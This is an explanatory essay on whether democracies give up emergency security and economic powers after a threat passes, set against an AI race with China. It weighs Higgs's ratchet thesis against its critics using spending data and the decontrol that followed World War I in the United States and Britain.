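# Whether emergency security powers in democracies recede after the threat passes

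## The ratchet thesis and the case against it

An emergency power is authority beyond a government's normal powers that it gains or uses because of a declared or perceived threat. Democracies have used such powers during wars, depressions and terrorist campaigns to draft soldiers, fix prices, censor newspapers and detain people without trial. Governments usually promise to give the powers up when the danger passes. Some write the promise into the law with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Economists, historians and lawyers have argued for decades about how often governments keep that promise.

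The argument now bears on the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Winning might take more secrecy, more surveillance and more government control over private laboratories. Critics say that a democracy that races an autocracy this way sacrifices the values it set out to defend. Defenders of the race reply that the sacrifices would be temporary. That is partly a claim about how democracies behave after emergencies, and there are enough past emergencies to check it.

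### Four yardsticks

Whether an emergency power has receded depends on what one measures. The easiest things to count are how much the government spends and how many people it employs or conscripts. Other measures are what the law still permits officials to do, whether the agencies the government created for the emergency still exist, and how often officials use the power and against whom.

Different measures of retreat can lead to opposite conclusions about the same power. The Feed and Forage Act of 1861, a Civil War statute, lets the American military buy supplies before Congress has appropriated the money. Most of the Union army went home within a year of the Confederate surrender, so a count of soldiers in 1866 would have shown a rapid retreat, but the authority stayed on the books. The government used it to pay for the invasion of Cambodia in the early 1970s, as the legal scholar Oren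 Gross notes in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). The president invoked it again three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Higgs's model

The economist Robert Higgs gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American federal government grew from the 1890s onwards. His claim, the ratchet thesis, is that state power rises in a crisis and afterwards falls only part of the way back. Higgs drew the process as a line on a graph, which Lanke (2014), in *Crisis and Leviathan by Robert Higgs*, describes in Higgs's own words. Time runs along the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows the logarithm of an ideal index of the size of government, so the slope of the line is government's rate of growth. Coyne (2024), in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, goes through the five stages:

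1. Before the crisis, government grows at its ordinary rate.
2. The crisis comes, citizens call on the government to act, and the state expands quickly.
3. The expansion matures and reaches its peak.
4. Retrenchment follows, and the state shrinks from that peak.
5. Ordinary growth resumes, but along a higher path than government would have followed had the crisis never happened.

The last stage compares the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one. Suppose the index stands at 100 and grows 2 percent a year. A crisis drives it to 250, and five years after the crisis began it has dropped back to 130. Government is 30 points larger than before, but it would have reached about 110 without the crisis, so the crisis accounts for only about 20 of those points. A before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the ratchet whenever government was already growing.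 One reason the dispute has lasted so long is that nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis, and nobody has built Higgs's ideal index.

Higgs did not think every crisis works this way. The depression of the 1890s brought no federal work relief and no schemes to prop up farm prices because, under the dominant ideology, these were not the government's business. The same ideology allowed vigorous federal action against labor unrest in Chicago, where public order seemed at stake. On his account, this changed in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century, when political and business elites came to favor an active state. A crisis therefore enlarges government only where people already believe government should respond, and the response can then shift their beliefs further.

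Higgs gives several reasons why the state doesn't shrink all the way back. In an article for Econlib, an online economics library, he writes that wartime powers become embedded in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings, which continue to contribute to the growth of government in peacetime. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from World War II. Agencies also last. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the American stock market, is a product of the Great Depression. People who benefit from the new arrangements then push to keep them.

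Emergencies also have lasting effects through the officials who serve in them. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), a post on the History News Network, Higgs points to the circle around Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Young lawyers and academics who served in wartime Washington went home with contacts, habits and a liking for government work. Several of them later ran American foreign and defense policy in the Cold War, an influence that federal spending figures don't capture.

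Higgs gives most weight to ideology, and Coyne sets out how Higgs thinks a crisis changes it. Officials get better at running controls, which makes the controls less irritating. Children grow up who never knew the earlier arrangements. Removing some controls also makes people more willing to accept the rest, because it reassures them that their freedoms are safe. If this is right, visible repeal after a war is not evidence against Higgs, and one has to look at what remained.

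Higgs also insists that government growth be measured by more than spending. In the Econlib article, he distinguishes the size of government from its scope, the number of matters it tries to control, and its power, its capacity to coerce. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately widened the federal government's scope and power, but the program took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending. He complained that economists who tested his thesis on spending alone had misread it. The complaint is fair, but it makes the thesis harder to test, since there is no tidy data series for scope or power.

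### The missing mechanism

The most direct attack on the ratchet thesis came from Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors then at the University of Chicago. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they examined how far judges should defer to the executive in an emergency. Civil libertarians had warned that deference does lasting damage because each emergency leaves the executive with more power than it had before, and the next one adds still more. This thesis is narrower than Higgs's, since it concerns constitutional rights and the presidency, while he wrote mainly about government's hold on the economy. But both versions depend on some reason why power would grow more easily than it shrinks.

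Posner and Vermeule argue that proponents of the ratchet thesis have not identified a mechanism that lets constitutional powers rise in an emergency and then stops them from falling. They also find the implied psychology odd. If powers always outlast the threat, people should notice, and a legislature that expected every grant of power to be permanent would hesitate before making one.

One possible mechanism for the ratchet is that people who live with identity checks or wiretaps for a few years come to regard them as normal, so nobody presses for repeal once the threat is gone. Social scientists describe this as a case of adaptive preferences. Posner and Vermeule treat the idea as a conjecture without proof. They also deny that a ratchet would have to be bad if it existed, because an emergency may reveal that the old rules were too weak, and going back to them would then be a mistake.

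Posner and Vermeule prefer to explain the rise of executive power by long-term changes in technology and population, which would have enlarged the executive with or without wars. They add that individual rights have also grown over the long run, which counts against the idea of a steady decline in rights. Some optimists have gone further and proposed a ratchet in favor of liberty, in which successive emergencies leave rights better protected. Posner and Vermeule reject that version too, and doubt that emergencies work as ratchets in either direction.

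Sweden is good evidence for the trend explanation. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in an Econlib post (2014), objected to Higgs that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. Figures that Higgs himself reproduces support this. Swedish government spending rose from 10.4 percent of national output in 1913 to 64.1 percent in 1996. In the United States, which fought in both wars, it rose from 7.5 to 32.4 percent.

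Sweden shows that government can grow enormously without a war at home, but it does not show that wars have no lasting effects. Higgs describes crises as jumps on top of a century-long trend, and he thinks each crisis changes the conditions from which the trend continues. Most of the Swedish growth came after 1937, when the modern welfare state took shape, and the size of a welfare state is weak evidence of whether a government gives up censorship or detention without trial.

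### How exceptional measures become ordinary

Earlier in 2003, Gross had offered something close to a mechanism for the ratchet. He disputed the belief that emergencies can be kept separate from normal times, so that harsh measures are confined to the emergency and end with it. He describes several ways these measures extend beyond it.

The simplest way for emergency powers to outlast a threat is renewal. Legislatures repeatedly extend temporary laws and eventually make them permanent. The powers tend to broaden along the way, while the original safeguards weaken. For this reason, Gross doubted that the sunset clauses in the Patriot Act, the American surveillance and policing law of 2001, would make much difference.

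Another is escalation, which he compares to a patient's growing tolerance for a drug. Each new crisis starts from the powers used in the last one, which by then look moderate. His example is a set of emergency regulations that Britain imposed on Palestine in 1945. The Jewish community there denounced them as creating a police state. Israel nonetheless kept them after independence, and in 1951 the opposition leader Menachem Begin called them Nazi and tyrannical. Begin's own government later reformed the detention powers but said that a state under siege needed special measures. Almost all the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote.

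Emergency powers also spread to new uses. An Israeli ordinance of 1948 allowed ministers to issue emergency regulations, and until the early 1970s they used this power sparingly and mostly for security. From 1974 they used it almost routinely in labor disputes and monetary matters, because ordering strikers back to work was easier than negotiating with them. Gross describes a similar spread in Ireland, using a sequence from the legal scholar Dermot Walsh. The legislature first passes a law against terrorists. The police then stretch the law, still only in terrorist cases, and the public and the judges accept this. Next the police use the stretched powers against ordinary criminals, and finally the legislature writes the practice into the ordinary criminal code.

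Courts also contribute to the ratchet. American judges apply the same constitutional rules in terrorism cases and ordinary criminal cases, so a ruling that loosens a rule in a terrorism case loosens it for everyone. Government reorganizations also outlast the events that prompted them. As Gross's article went to press, Congress was approving the Department of Homeland Security, the largest reorganization of the federal government in fifty years.

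Gross's longest example is the British right to silence. After a bomb killed eight soldiers in County Tyrone in August 1988, the government introduced several measures for Northern Ireland, including one that allowed courts to hold a suspect's silence against him. Ministers defended it as a way to counter terrorists who had trained themselves to say nothing under questioning. But the order covered every suspect in Northern Ireland, and the government had put it into ordinary criminal law rather than the existing emergency legislation. In 1994 Parliament passed nearly identical provisions for England and Wales.

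Gross concludes that six years of debate had accustomed the British public to the idea that this right was negotiable, but his own evidence is more mixed. Objections were much louder in 1994 than in 1988, which would be surprising if the public had got used to the idea. Ordinary party politics could explain the vote, since the government had a comfortable majority and the Labour Party abstained. The Northern Irish order clearly did provide a finished text and a precedent that the home secretary could cite.

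Gross's examples show that governments have taken these routes. He chose the examples because the powers stayed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often powers lapse. Because he distrusts emergency law, he argues that in an extreme case officials should openly break the law and let the public ratify or condemn what they did, so that the exception never becomes part of the law.

### Old wishes and new opportunities

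Mark Tushnet, a constitutional lawyer, replied to Posner and Vermeule in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004). He agreed that the evidence for ratchets and for panic was weak, but proposed that many officials want more control over the population even before an emergency, and that opposition holds them back. An emergency removes or weakens that opposition. Officials can then use public fear to pass measures they already wanted, which gives them a motive to exaggerate the threat.

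In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) separate two points in Tushnet's response. The first is that emergencies bring new information. Airline security before September 11 rested on the assumptions that hijackers did not want to die and could not fly the plane, and the attacks proved both wrong. The second is that emergencies change what is politically possible, even where officials have learned nothing new. Posner and Vermeule accept both points but dispute his gloomy tone. They argue that politicians use tricks in quiet times too, and that there is no reason to think them more cynical in a war.

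They then list benefits that Americans gained from emergencies. The Civil War brought emancipation, and the Great Depression brought social security and labor regulation. Women entered industry in large numbers during World War II, which had lasting effects on relations between the sexes. States often extend the vote during or after wars, since it is hard to tell soldiers that they may fight but not vote. On this view, courts that defer in an emergency may be right to do so, because the changes they allow are often good.

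Posner and Vermeule's list answers Tushnet's pessimism, but they concede a good deal to the ratchet thesis, because every item on it is a change that outlived its emergency. They have shifted the question from whether such changes last to whether anyone should regret them. Somebody who has promised that a sacrifice will be temporary cannot do the same, because the promise is false if the power turns out to be permanent, even if the power is also useful.

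Tushnet's account also supplies part of the missing mechanism. An official who wanted a power before the emergency will still want it afterwards. The opposition that once blocked the power may revive, but it now has to win a repeal rather than just stop a law from passing.

Warren Samuels, an institutionalist economist, argued that a particular ideology drives Higgs's account, that Higgs misunderstands how far command and control reach into any economy, and that he neglects rival explanations. Higgs treats a market with few controls as the normal condition and counts each control as an addition. Institutionalists reply that government already shapes that market, because courts and legislatures decide what counts as property and whose claims the police will enforce. On this view, wartime rent control shifts protection from landlords to tenants, and it is less clear that government has grown.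 The criticism has force for price controls and labor law, but much less for secrecy or detention, where it is easy to tell whether the state may now lock up people it previously could not.

### A ratchet between two rivals

Most of this literature deals with a single country and a crisis that ends, but followers of Higgs have begun to extend it. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk 2025) introduces a model by Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm of relations between the United States and China since the 1970s, in which each government's expansion acts as a crisis for the other. China builds up, the United States responds, and China builds up further because of that response. Governments have fewer chances to retrench than in Higgs's original model, because retrenchment, the fourth stage, requires a pause that neither side allows the other. However, the same collection includes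 an attempt to explain why nuclear arsenals began to shrink from the mid-1960s, during the Cold War, so rivalry evidently does not rule out every retreat. These writers work within Higgs's school and in the journal he helped to found, and their model is better treated as a hypothesis about an AI race than as evidence of how one would go.

### What each side predicts

Posner and Vermeule deny the ratchet thesis. In a later book, according to the Washington Examiner review *Executive Action*, they also argue that emergencies decay, because the American constitutional system does not allow unconstrained power to last long. The ratchet thesis and this view lead to rival expectations for each yardstick.

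| Yardstick | If the ratchet thesis holds | If emergency powers decay |
|---|---|---|
| Money and people | Both fall from the peak, then grow along a higher path | Both return to the trend that technology and population set |
| Legal authority | Legislatures renew temporary laws, then make them permanent | Laws lapse or legislatures repeal them, except where the emergency exposed a real gap |
| Organizations | Agencies outlive the threat and find new work | Agencies close or shrink unless peacetime has a need for them |
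| Actual use | Officials turn the power to matters unrelated to the threat | Officials use the power less as the danger fades |

If Tushnet is right, the measures that last longest should be the ones officials had requested and been refused before the emergency, which gives another way to test his account.

Both sides can explain away evidence against them. A defender of the ratchet thesis can describe any repeal as the retrenchment that Higgs expected, and a critic can call any surviving power an improvement. The best test cases are therefore those in which a government said in advance that a power was temporary, because the reader can check whether the government kept to its own date and what officials did with the power afterward.

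## What public spending shows after a century of wars

Public spending has the longest and most complete records of the four yardsticks, so most statistical tests of the ratchet thesis rely on it. Economists usually extend the prewar trend to estimate what the government would have spent without the war.

Researchers must also decide which spending to count. After a war, a government owes interest to its lenders and pensions to its veterans. These bills can keep spending high for decades without giving officials any new authority. Many researchers therefore subtract debt interest, veterans' benefits and defense, then check whether the remaining civilian spending also rose.

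### The American figures

Federal outlays, the money the US government pays out in a year, were 1.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy produces) in 1916, the year before the United States entered World War I. They peaked at 23.6 percent in 1919 and had fallen to 3.0 percent by 1927, according to the Office of Senator Ron Johnson's *Federal spending as a percent of GDP*, which draws on White House budget data. For World War II, the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* give 9.8 percent in 1940, 43.6 percent in 1944 and 11.6 percent in 1948. Both times, more than nine-tenths of the wartime rise was gone within eight years of the peak.

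Whether the rest counts as a ratchet depends on the trend we assume the share would have followed without the war. The table uses two alternatives, one in which the share stays at its prewar level and one in which it keeps changing at its prewar pace, measured over 1910–16 for the first war and 1930–40 for the second.

| War | Before | Peak | After | Excess over a flat path | Excess over the prewar trend |
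|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World War I | 1.4% (1916) | 23.6% (1919) | 3.0% (1927) | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| World War II | 9.8% (1940) | 43.6% (1944) | 11.6% (1948) | 1.8 points | −3.3 points |

Assuming that public spending's share of the economy would have stayed at its prewar level without the wars, World War I and World War II left similar lasting increases. Assuming instead that the share would have followed its prewar trend, the lasting increase from World War I is larger and the one from World War II disappears, because the share had been falling before 1916 but nearly tripled during the 1930s.

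Neither trend line is very reliable. Federal spending did fall as a share of national output before 1916. *A Further Historical Review* (Copeland 1961), which uses a broader measure of that spending, shows a drop from 3.4 percent in 1889–98 to 2.9 percent in 1904–13. But the share fell because the economy grew faster than the government, which was also expanding, and extending the line to 1927 implies federal spending of about 0.3 percent of GDP. The World War II line extends the emergency spending of the Depression into a period of prosperity. The choice of final year also affects the comparison, since 1948 was the postwar low. By 1950 outlays had risen to 15.6 percent, almost 6 points above the 1940 level but still slightly below the extended trend.

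According to figures Wallis compiled in *Federal government expenditure, by major function*, interest and veterans' benefits made up 55 percent of federal spending in 1927. Excluding these costs of war, as well as defense and foreign affairs, federal spending was about 0.7 percent of GDP, roughly the same as in 1910.

Civilian spending was a smaller share of GDP after World War II than before it. The same *Historical Tables* show that outlays other than defense, interest, veterans and international affairs fell from about 6.5 percent of GDP in 1940 to 2.1 percent in 1948. Work relief and other Depression programs account for much of the 1940 figure, so the drop partly reflects the end of a different emergency. Even so, these totals show no sign that the war had expanded civilian government by the late 1940s.

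### Britain's plateaus

The British evidence is more favorable to the ratchet thesis. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found that British public spending settled at a higher level after each World War, which they called the displacement effect. An old explanation for such lasting increases was Adam Smith's argument that governments never manage to repay what they borrow in wartime, so the interest permanently adds to the budget.

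Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, checked whether such bills could explain the plateaus. They converted British government spending from 1890 to 1955 to pounds per head at 1900 prices, then removed debt interest, war pensions and compensation for war damage, and finally defense. They still found a displacement after each subtraction, even though debt interest alone had reached almost 30 percent of government spending just after World War I. They warned that removing all defense spending probably removes too much. If government spending is limited by the taxes people will tolerate, a government with a smaller army might have spent the money on something else.

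The displacement is much clearer for World War II than for World War I. In Peacock and Wiseman's figures, civilian spending per head rose by 30 percent from 1900 to 1910, 31 percent from 1910 to 1920 and 33 percent from 1920 to 1928, so the decade that contains World War I hardly stands out. Between 1938 and 1950, civilian spending per head rose by 60 percent while output per head barely moved. Spending then leveled off.

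### Permanent steps and slow fades

Extending a trend by eye, as in the table above, can make a temporary shock to spending look permanent. Budgets change slowly, so each year's spending resembles the last, a pattern statisticians call serial correlation. As a result, a temporary shock can take years to fade.

In *War Making and State Making*, Rasler and Thompson (1985) tested whether wars raised spending and taxes permanently, using intervention models developed by the statisticians Box and Tiao. These models estimate how a series normally changes from year to year, then whether an event shifted it permanently or only temporarily. The records covered Britain (1700–1980), the United States (1792–1980), France (1815–1979) and Japan (1878–1980). The largest conflicts, which they call global wars, tended to be followed by abrupt, permanent increases in both civilian and war-related spending,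 while most other wars between states had only temporary effects. The pattern did not hold everywhere, but they also found permanent increases before 1900, which the modern welfare state cannot explain.

A test on the United States alone gave the thesis less support. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined federal spending since 1800 and saw apparent ratchets at the Civil War, the two World Wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and serial correlation, he could clearly identify only those of World War I and the Depression. Both occurred close to the time when the underlying growth rate changed, early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that the main puzzle is why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.

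Holcombe's later article, *The Growth of the Federal Government in the 1920s* (1996), reports that federal spending per head was about $80 in both 1870 and 1895, in 1990 dollars. Spending has generally grown since then. Outlays rose from 3.0 percent of GDP in 1929 to 23.0 percent in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' regularly updated series, *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* (2013).

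Holcombe's later article also shows how a flat total can hide growth. Federal spending per head barely changed between 1924 and 1929, but spending left over from World War I was falling. Excluding the military, veterans and interest, spending per head rose by 27 percent, from a level already about three times that of 1916. Holcombe attributes the growth of the 1920s to Progressive Era policies that Republican governments continued. The size of the increase in civilian spending is uncertain because Holcombe and Wallis evidently classify the same budget differently. Civilian spending makes up 40 percent of the 1927 federal total in Holcombe's figures but only 24 percent in Wallis's.

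Higgs thinks crises change beliefs about government and so can raise the trend itself, which would answer Holcombe's puzzle. Spending data from one country can't settle the matter, because the American trend changed only once, around the time of the Progressive movement, the federal income tax of 1913 and World War I, and any of them could be responsible. British data complicate the question further, because civilian spending there has its clearest step up after World War II, a war for which Holcombe could not clearly identify an American ratchet.

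### Transfers and taxes after World War II

Later studies looked at what governments spend money on as well as how much they spend. Hugh Rockoff (1998) found little evidence of a ratchet in civilian spending around several American wars. Dudley and Witt (2004) found a permanent rise in the civilian share of public spending after World War I in five countries, including Britain, Germany and the United States. Beetsma, Cukierman and Giuliodori (2016) summarize both results in *The Political Economy of Redistribution in the U.S.* and report their own finding of a ratchet in transfers, which are payments, such as pensions and veterans' benefits, for which the government receives nothing in return.

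Beetsma and colleagues used annual American data from the start of the Depression to measure how transfers changed in years when defense spending rose as a share of GDP and in years when it fell. Without a ratchet, the two effects should cancel out over a war. Instead, transfers hardly fell during military build-ups and rose clearly when defense spending shrank. The researchers put the net increase in transfers between 1940 and 1950 at almost 4 percent of GDP. Taxes also showed a ratchet, even after they set aside the money needed for defense and debt. Both ratchets vanished when they left World War II out of the data, so the finding may apply only to that war.

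Their explanation starts in the 1930s, when most voters wanted more redistribution than the wealthier legislators who controlled the agenda in Congress would allow. The war then pushed taxes above what either group wanted. Wartime taxes stay in force until Congress votes to change them, so the legislators could offer a package that cut taxes somewhat and spent part of the defense savings on benefits. Both groups preferred this to keeping taxes at wartime levels. This is the kind of mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said the ratchet thesis lacked, at least for taxes and benefits.

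The finding is consistent with the shrinking remainder of 1948, because the broadest measure of transfers includes veterans' benefits and grants to foreign governments, which the earlier calculation subtracted. Much of the immediate increase came from the G.I. Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education, home loans and unemployment support. Its costs later fell, but Social Security lasted, and Beetsma and colleagues credit wartime and postwar legislation with adding about 0.5 percent of GDP to it by 1951 and slightly over 2 percent by 1960. Their estimate assumes that Congress would have passed none of that legislation without World War II and the Korean War, which is generous because in their own model the demand originates in the Depression.

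Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano (2024), in *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US*, reran the test on the same data for 1931–2002. They first reproduced the original result, in which each 10 points of GDP cut from defense went with a rise of about 1.1 points in transfers, while increases in defense produced no measurable fall in transfers. They then let the effects differ between booms and slower years, counting a boom as any year after output per head had grown by more than 1.58 percent. With this change, the ratchet in transfers was no longer statistically significant for the full period. It was significant again when they started in 1937, which left out most of the Depression, but only in booms.

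In years of slower growth, Granese and colleagues found a "reverse ratchet", in which transfers rose and tax revenue fell as defense spending went up. The largest build-up in the data, in the early 1940s, came during a boom, so this estimate rests on much smaller changes in defense spending. Their result for booms is more useful here, because it suggests that postwar prosperity helped preserve the wartime fiscal system and that the same war followed by a long slump might have left less of that system in place.

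### What spending cannot measure

None of this addresses Higgs's objection that spending does not capture the scope and power of government. In a passage that the blog Liberty and Responsibility quoted in 2013, he calls economists without a numerical data set "more or less at sea, or in denial".

Spending can be a misleading measure of government power. A government that drafts soldiers at low pay spends less than one that hires volunteers at the market wage, yet it exercises more power over its citizens. Censorship costs the treasury very little. The low civilian spending of 1948 is therefore almost no guide to which wartime powers were still in force. Spending can also overstate government power. The G.I. Bill was expensive, but a veteran's college grant gives officials no new authority over anyone.

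The reply protects the thesis from Holcombe's and Rockoff's negative results, but if flat spending after a war doesn't count against a ratchet in power, Britain's higher spending plateaus can't support one either. Higgs would have to show the ratchet in scope and power directly, which requires some way of weighing unlike changes, such as the end of rationing against the survival of a new tax. It is not obvious how to do this, and a historian who chooses the examples afterwards can find a ratchet after almost any war.

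Some parts of the state's expansion can still be measured. According to Beetsma and colleagues, the number of Americans paying income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. In 1943 the government began withholding the tax at source. After the war, the top rate fell only from 94 to 91 percent, and withholding continued. A fair test of the wider claim would list the controls in force at the peak of a war, chosen without regard to whether they lasted, and count how many were still in force five or ten years afterwards.

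## The United States and Britain after World War I

A rough version of that count is possible for World War I. The American and British governments both took control of much of their economies within a few years and had given up most of that control by 1922.

Britain's main emergency law was the Defence of the Realm Act of August 1914, which let ministers make regulations for the duration of the war without asking Parliament to pass each one. The regulations allowed censorship and the detention without trial of people with hostile origins or associations. By the Armistice of November 11, 1918, the government controlled the railways, the coal mines and most shipping. It bought 85 percent of imported food and fixed many prices, according to *The role of the treasury in the formation of British economic policy* (Newman, 1972). The Ministry of Munitions alone ran about 250 factories and supervised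 another 20,000 works. Parliament introduced military conscription in 1916, but ministers never tried to conscript workers for industry.

The United States built a similar system during its nineteen months at war. As Rockoff describes, the Food Administration controlled food processors and dealers through licenses, and the Fuel Administration set the price of coal at the mine. The War Industries Board decided which orders factories should fill first. In December 1917 the government took over the railroads. Congress also restricted speech. The Espionage Act of 1917 punished interference with recruiting, and its May 1918 amendments, known as the Sedition Act, made it a crime to use "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the government, the flag or the armed forces.

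### American demobilization

The American army had 3,685,458 men at the Armistice and no plan for sending them home. *Occupation and Demobilization, 1918–1923* (Neumann and Makowicki, 2019) recounts that army planners delivered their first proposal eleven days later. The war was costing $50 million a day, families wanted their soldiers back, and the Democrats had just lost both houses of Congress. By December 5 the War Department had canceled or reduced contracts worth $2.5 billion.

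The War Industries Board closed on January 1, 1919, seven weeks after the fighting stopped. Its chairman, the financier Bernard Baruch, explained that canceled contracts had ended the shortage of materials, according to a December 1918 press report, *Accept Baruch's Resignation from the War Board*. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the board had often negotiated with industry rather than directed it. This probably made it easier to close than an agency that ran its own factories.

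By June 1920 the Regular Army was down to about 200,000 soldiers. A new defense act allowed about 300,000, but Congress kept cutting the army's size. Stewart, in *American Military History, Volume 2*, gives the limit for 1922 as 12,000 officers and 125,000 enlisted men, and the army stayed near that size until 1936. In early 1917, before the United States entered the war, it had numbered 133,000.

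The government took longer to give up the railroads. William McAdoo, who ran them for the government, asked Congress for five more years of federal control, and the rail unions wanted permanent nationalization. Congress refused both and passed a law that returned the lines to their owners on March 1, 1920. The law also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, new powers over minimum rates, mergers and the sale of railroad shares, so the government regulated the railroads more closely than it had before the war.

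Income tax fell more slowly. The top rate rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918 and was down to 25 percent in 1925, so Congress eventually reversed 52 of the 62 points it had added. Rockoff attributes the remaining increase mainly to debt interest and veterans' benefits.

### British decontrol

The best-known account of British decontrol is *The Abolition of Economic Controls, 1918–1921* by the economic historian R. H. Tawney. Tawney was a socialist who regretted much of what he described, and he published the article in 1943, when Britain was again under wartime controls. Newman draws heavily on it to trace the main steps. At the Armistice, the government had export bans on about 1,000 kinds of goods, and by March 1919 it had cut the list to 248. By June it had ended almost all control over manufacturing. The armed forces released over four million men in fifteen months, more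 than half of them by March 1919.

Britain took longer to lift its controls on food and coal. Ministers planned to close the Ministry of Food in September 1919, but food prices rose so sharply that summer that they kept the ministry and brought back some rationing. The last food controls ended in 1921, and the government gave up control of the coal mines in March of that year. As Tarran notes, the Railways Act of 1921 then returned the railways, merged into four companies, to their owners after seven years of government control. A plan to turn the Ministry of Munitions into a permanent Ministry of Supply failed, and the government kept only three of its munitions factories.

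### Why economic controls ended so quickly

According to Tawney, ministers had introduced each control to deal with a particular shortage and defended it as an exception, so they never made a general case for state control. He called the result a collectivism that was "entirely doctrineless". Once the shortages eased, shipowners, steelmakers and textile firms demanded their freedom back, and most of the press agreed. Lloyd George, the Liberal prime minister, depended on Conservative members of Parliament who were close to business.

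The law also made it easy to remove controls. Regulations under the Defence of the Realm Act lasted only as long as the war, and Parliament had set most other controls to expire within a year of the war's end. Ministers could therefore end a control by doing nothing, while keeping it required a new law.

Money mattered more in decisions about controls from 1920 onwards. The government had made £170 million from coal in 1918–19, but it lost more than £9 million in the first two months of 1921 and gave up control five months early. Around the same time, candidates campaigning against government waste defeated the coalition in three by-elections. In a letter quoted in *Reopening the Case of the Lloyd George Coalition* (1970), Lloyd George warned that this sentiment "may very well overwhelm us". Deep spending cuts in 1922, known as the Geddes Axe, removed most of the remaining controls.

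Historians disagree about how much ministers were giving in to pressure. Tawney describes a government with no view of its own, which interest groups could easily sway. Newman argues that ministers had mostly intended to drop the controls even before the Armistice. If she is right, British decontrol is weak evidence on whether a democracy can make officials give up power against their will. Coal is a better test, because Lloyd George told a colleague in April 1919 that the state would have to take on the mines eventually, yet his government handed them back two years later.

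The formal end of the war came too late to explain the speed of decontrol. Britain did not end the war for most legal purposes until August 31, 1921. The United States also remained legally at war until 1921, because the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Congress even passed an emergency law after the fighting was over, the Wartime Prohibition Act of November 21, 1918, which banned the sale of spirits from the following summer. In a case available on FindLaw, whiskey owners argued that the law had become void because the emergency had passed, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in December 1919.

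A formal end to the war cancelled the wartime laws that were still in force. In a joint resolution of March 3, 1921, the U.S. Congress (1921) directed officials and courts to treat the war as over when they applied most wartime laws. It made a few exceptions, including the Trading with the Enemy Act and rent control in Washington, which Congress had introduced eleven months after the Armistice. It also exempted the War Finance Corporation, an agency created in 1918 to finance war industries. That January, Congress had told the corporation to help farmers through a depression.

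The courts did not always treat the March resolution as decisive. In *Ex parte Sichofsky* (1921), a federal judge declined to say that the war had ended for purposes of a 1918 passport law. In July the U.S. Congress (1921) declared the state of war itself over.

### The powers Britain kept

British ministers put the wartime powers they wanted to keep into new laws. The Aliens Restriction Act of 1914 had let the government control whether foreigners could enter the country and where they lived. In December 1919 Parliament extended these powers into peacetime for one year. It then renewed them annually for half a century, until the Immigration Act of 1971 replaced them. Gross warned about this kind of routine renewal, and the annual deadline did not prevent it.

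The Emergency Powers Act of October 1920 let ministers rule by regulation during peacetime emergencies, and was aimed mainly at industrial unrest. Lloyd George had written in March 1919 that losing to striking miners would lead to "a soviet republic", and Parliament passed the act during a national coal strike. It allowed the government to proclaim an emergency when someone threatened the supply of food, water, fuel or transport. The act was much narrower than its wartime predecessor. A proclamation lasted at most a month, regulations lapsed after seven days unless Parliament approved them, and the government could not use them to ban strikes or conscript workers. Governments proclaimed about a dozen emergencies under the act, mostly because of strikes, before Parliament replaced it in 2004.

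The Official Secrets Act of December 1920 strengthened a prewar secrecy law. One section let a minister order cable companies to hand over telegrams sent to or from Britain. In 1967 the *Daily Express* revealed that officials were still routinely collecting cables. Parliament repealed the act in 2023.

In Ireland, the powers outlived the war because another conflict had begun. In August 1920, while the Irish Republican Army was fighting British rule, Parliament authorized the government to continue wartime-style regulations there and to try civilians by court-martial. Northern Ireland's new parliament adopted similar powers in 1922, at first for one year. It made them permanent in 1933, and they remained in force until 1973.

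Some wartime restrictions on everyday life also remained after the war. Before 1914, Britons could visit most of Europe without a passport. The war ended that, and in 1920 an international conference in Paris standardized passports instead of abolishing them. In the United States, a 1921 act quoted in *United States ex rel. Le Grazie v. Wallis* kept the wartime passport and visa rules for foreigners "until otherwise provided by law". Britain's Licensing Act of 1921 kept pub opening hours much shorter than before the war, and English pubs generally had to close in the afternoon until 1988.

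Political influence explains part of this pattern. Manufacturers had newspapers and members of Parliament to press their case against economic controls, while foreigners could not vote and few people knew about the telegrams. It explains the shorter pub hours less well, since brewers were a powerful lobby. They helped to get rid of the wartime liquor board, but the public supported the shorter hours because drunkenness had fallen.

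### Sedition, espionage and the Red Scare

The United States lifted its wartime limits on speech later than its economic controls, and only in part. Prosecutors brought roughly 1,500 cases under the Espionage Act and its 1918 amendments, including one against the socialist leader Eugene Debs, who received a ten-year sentence for an antiwar speech. Debs entered prison in April 1919, five months after the Armistice, and stayed until President Harding commuted his sentence in December 1921.

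The joint resolution of March 1921 repealed the Sedition Act and restored the original 1917 wording, but it did not cover past offenses. When the defendant in *Bentall v. United States* argued that his case should be thrown out because the country was no longer at war, the appeals court replied that the country had been at war when he committed the offense. Even the restored wording made it a crime, in any future war, to obstruct recruitment or try to cause insubordination in the armed forces, the two offenses for which the Supreme Court had upheld Debs's conviction.

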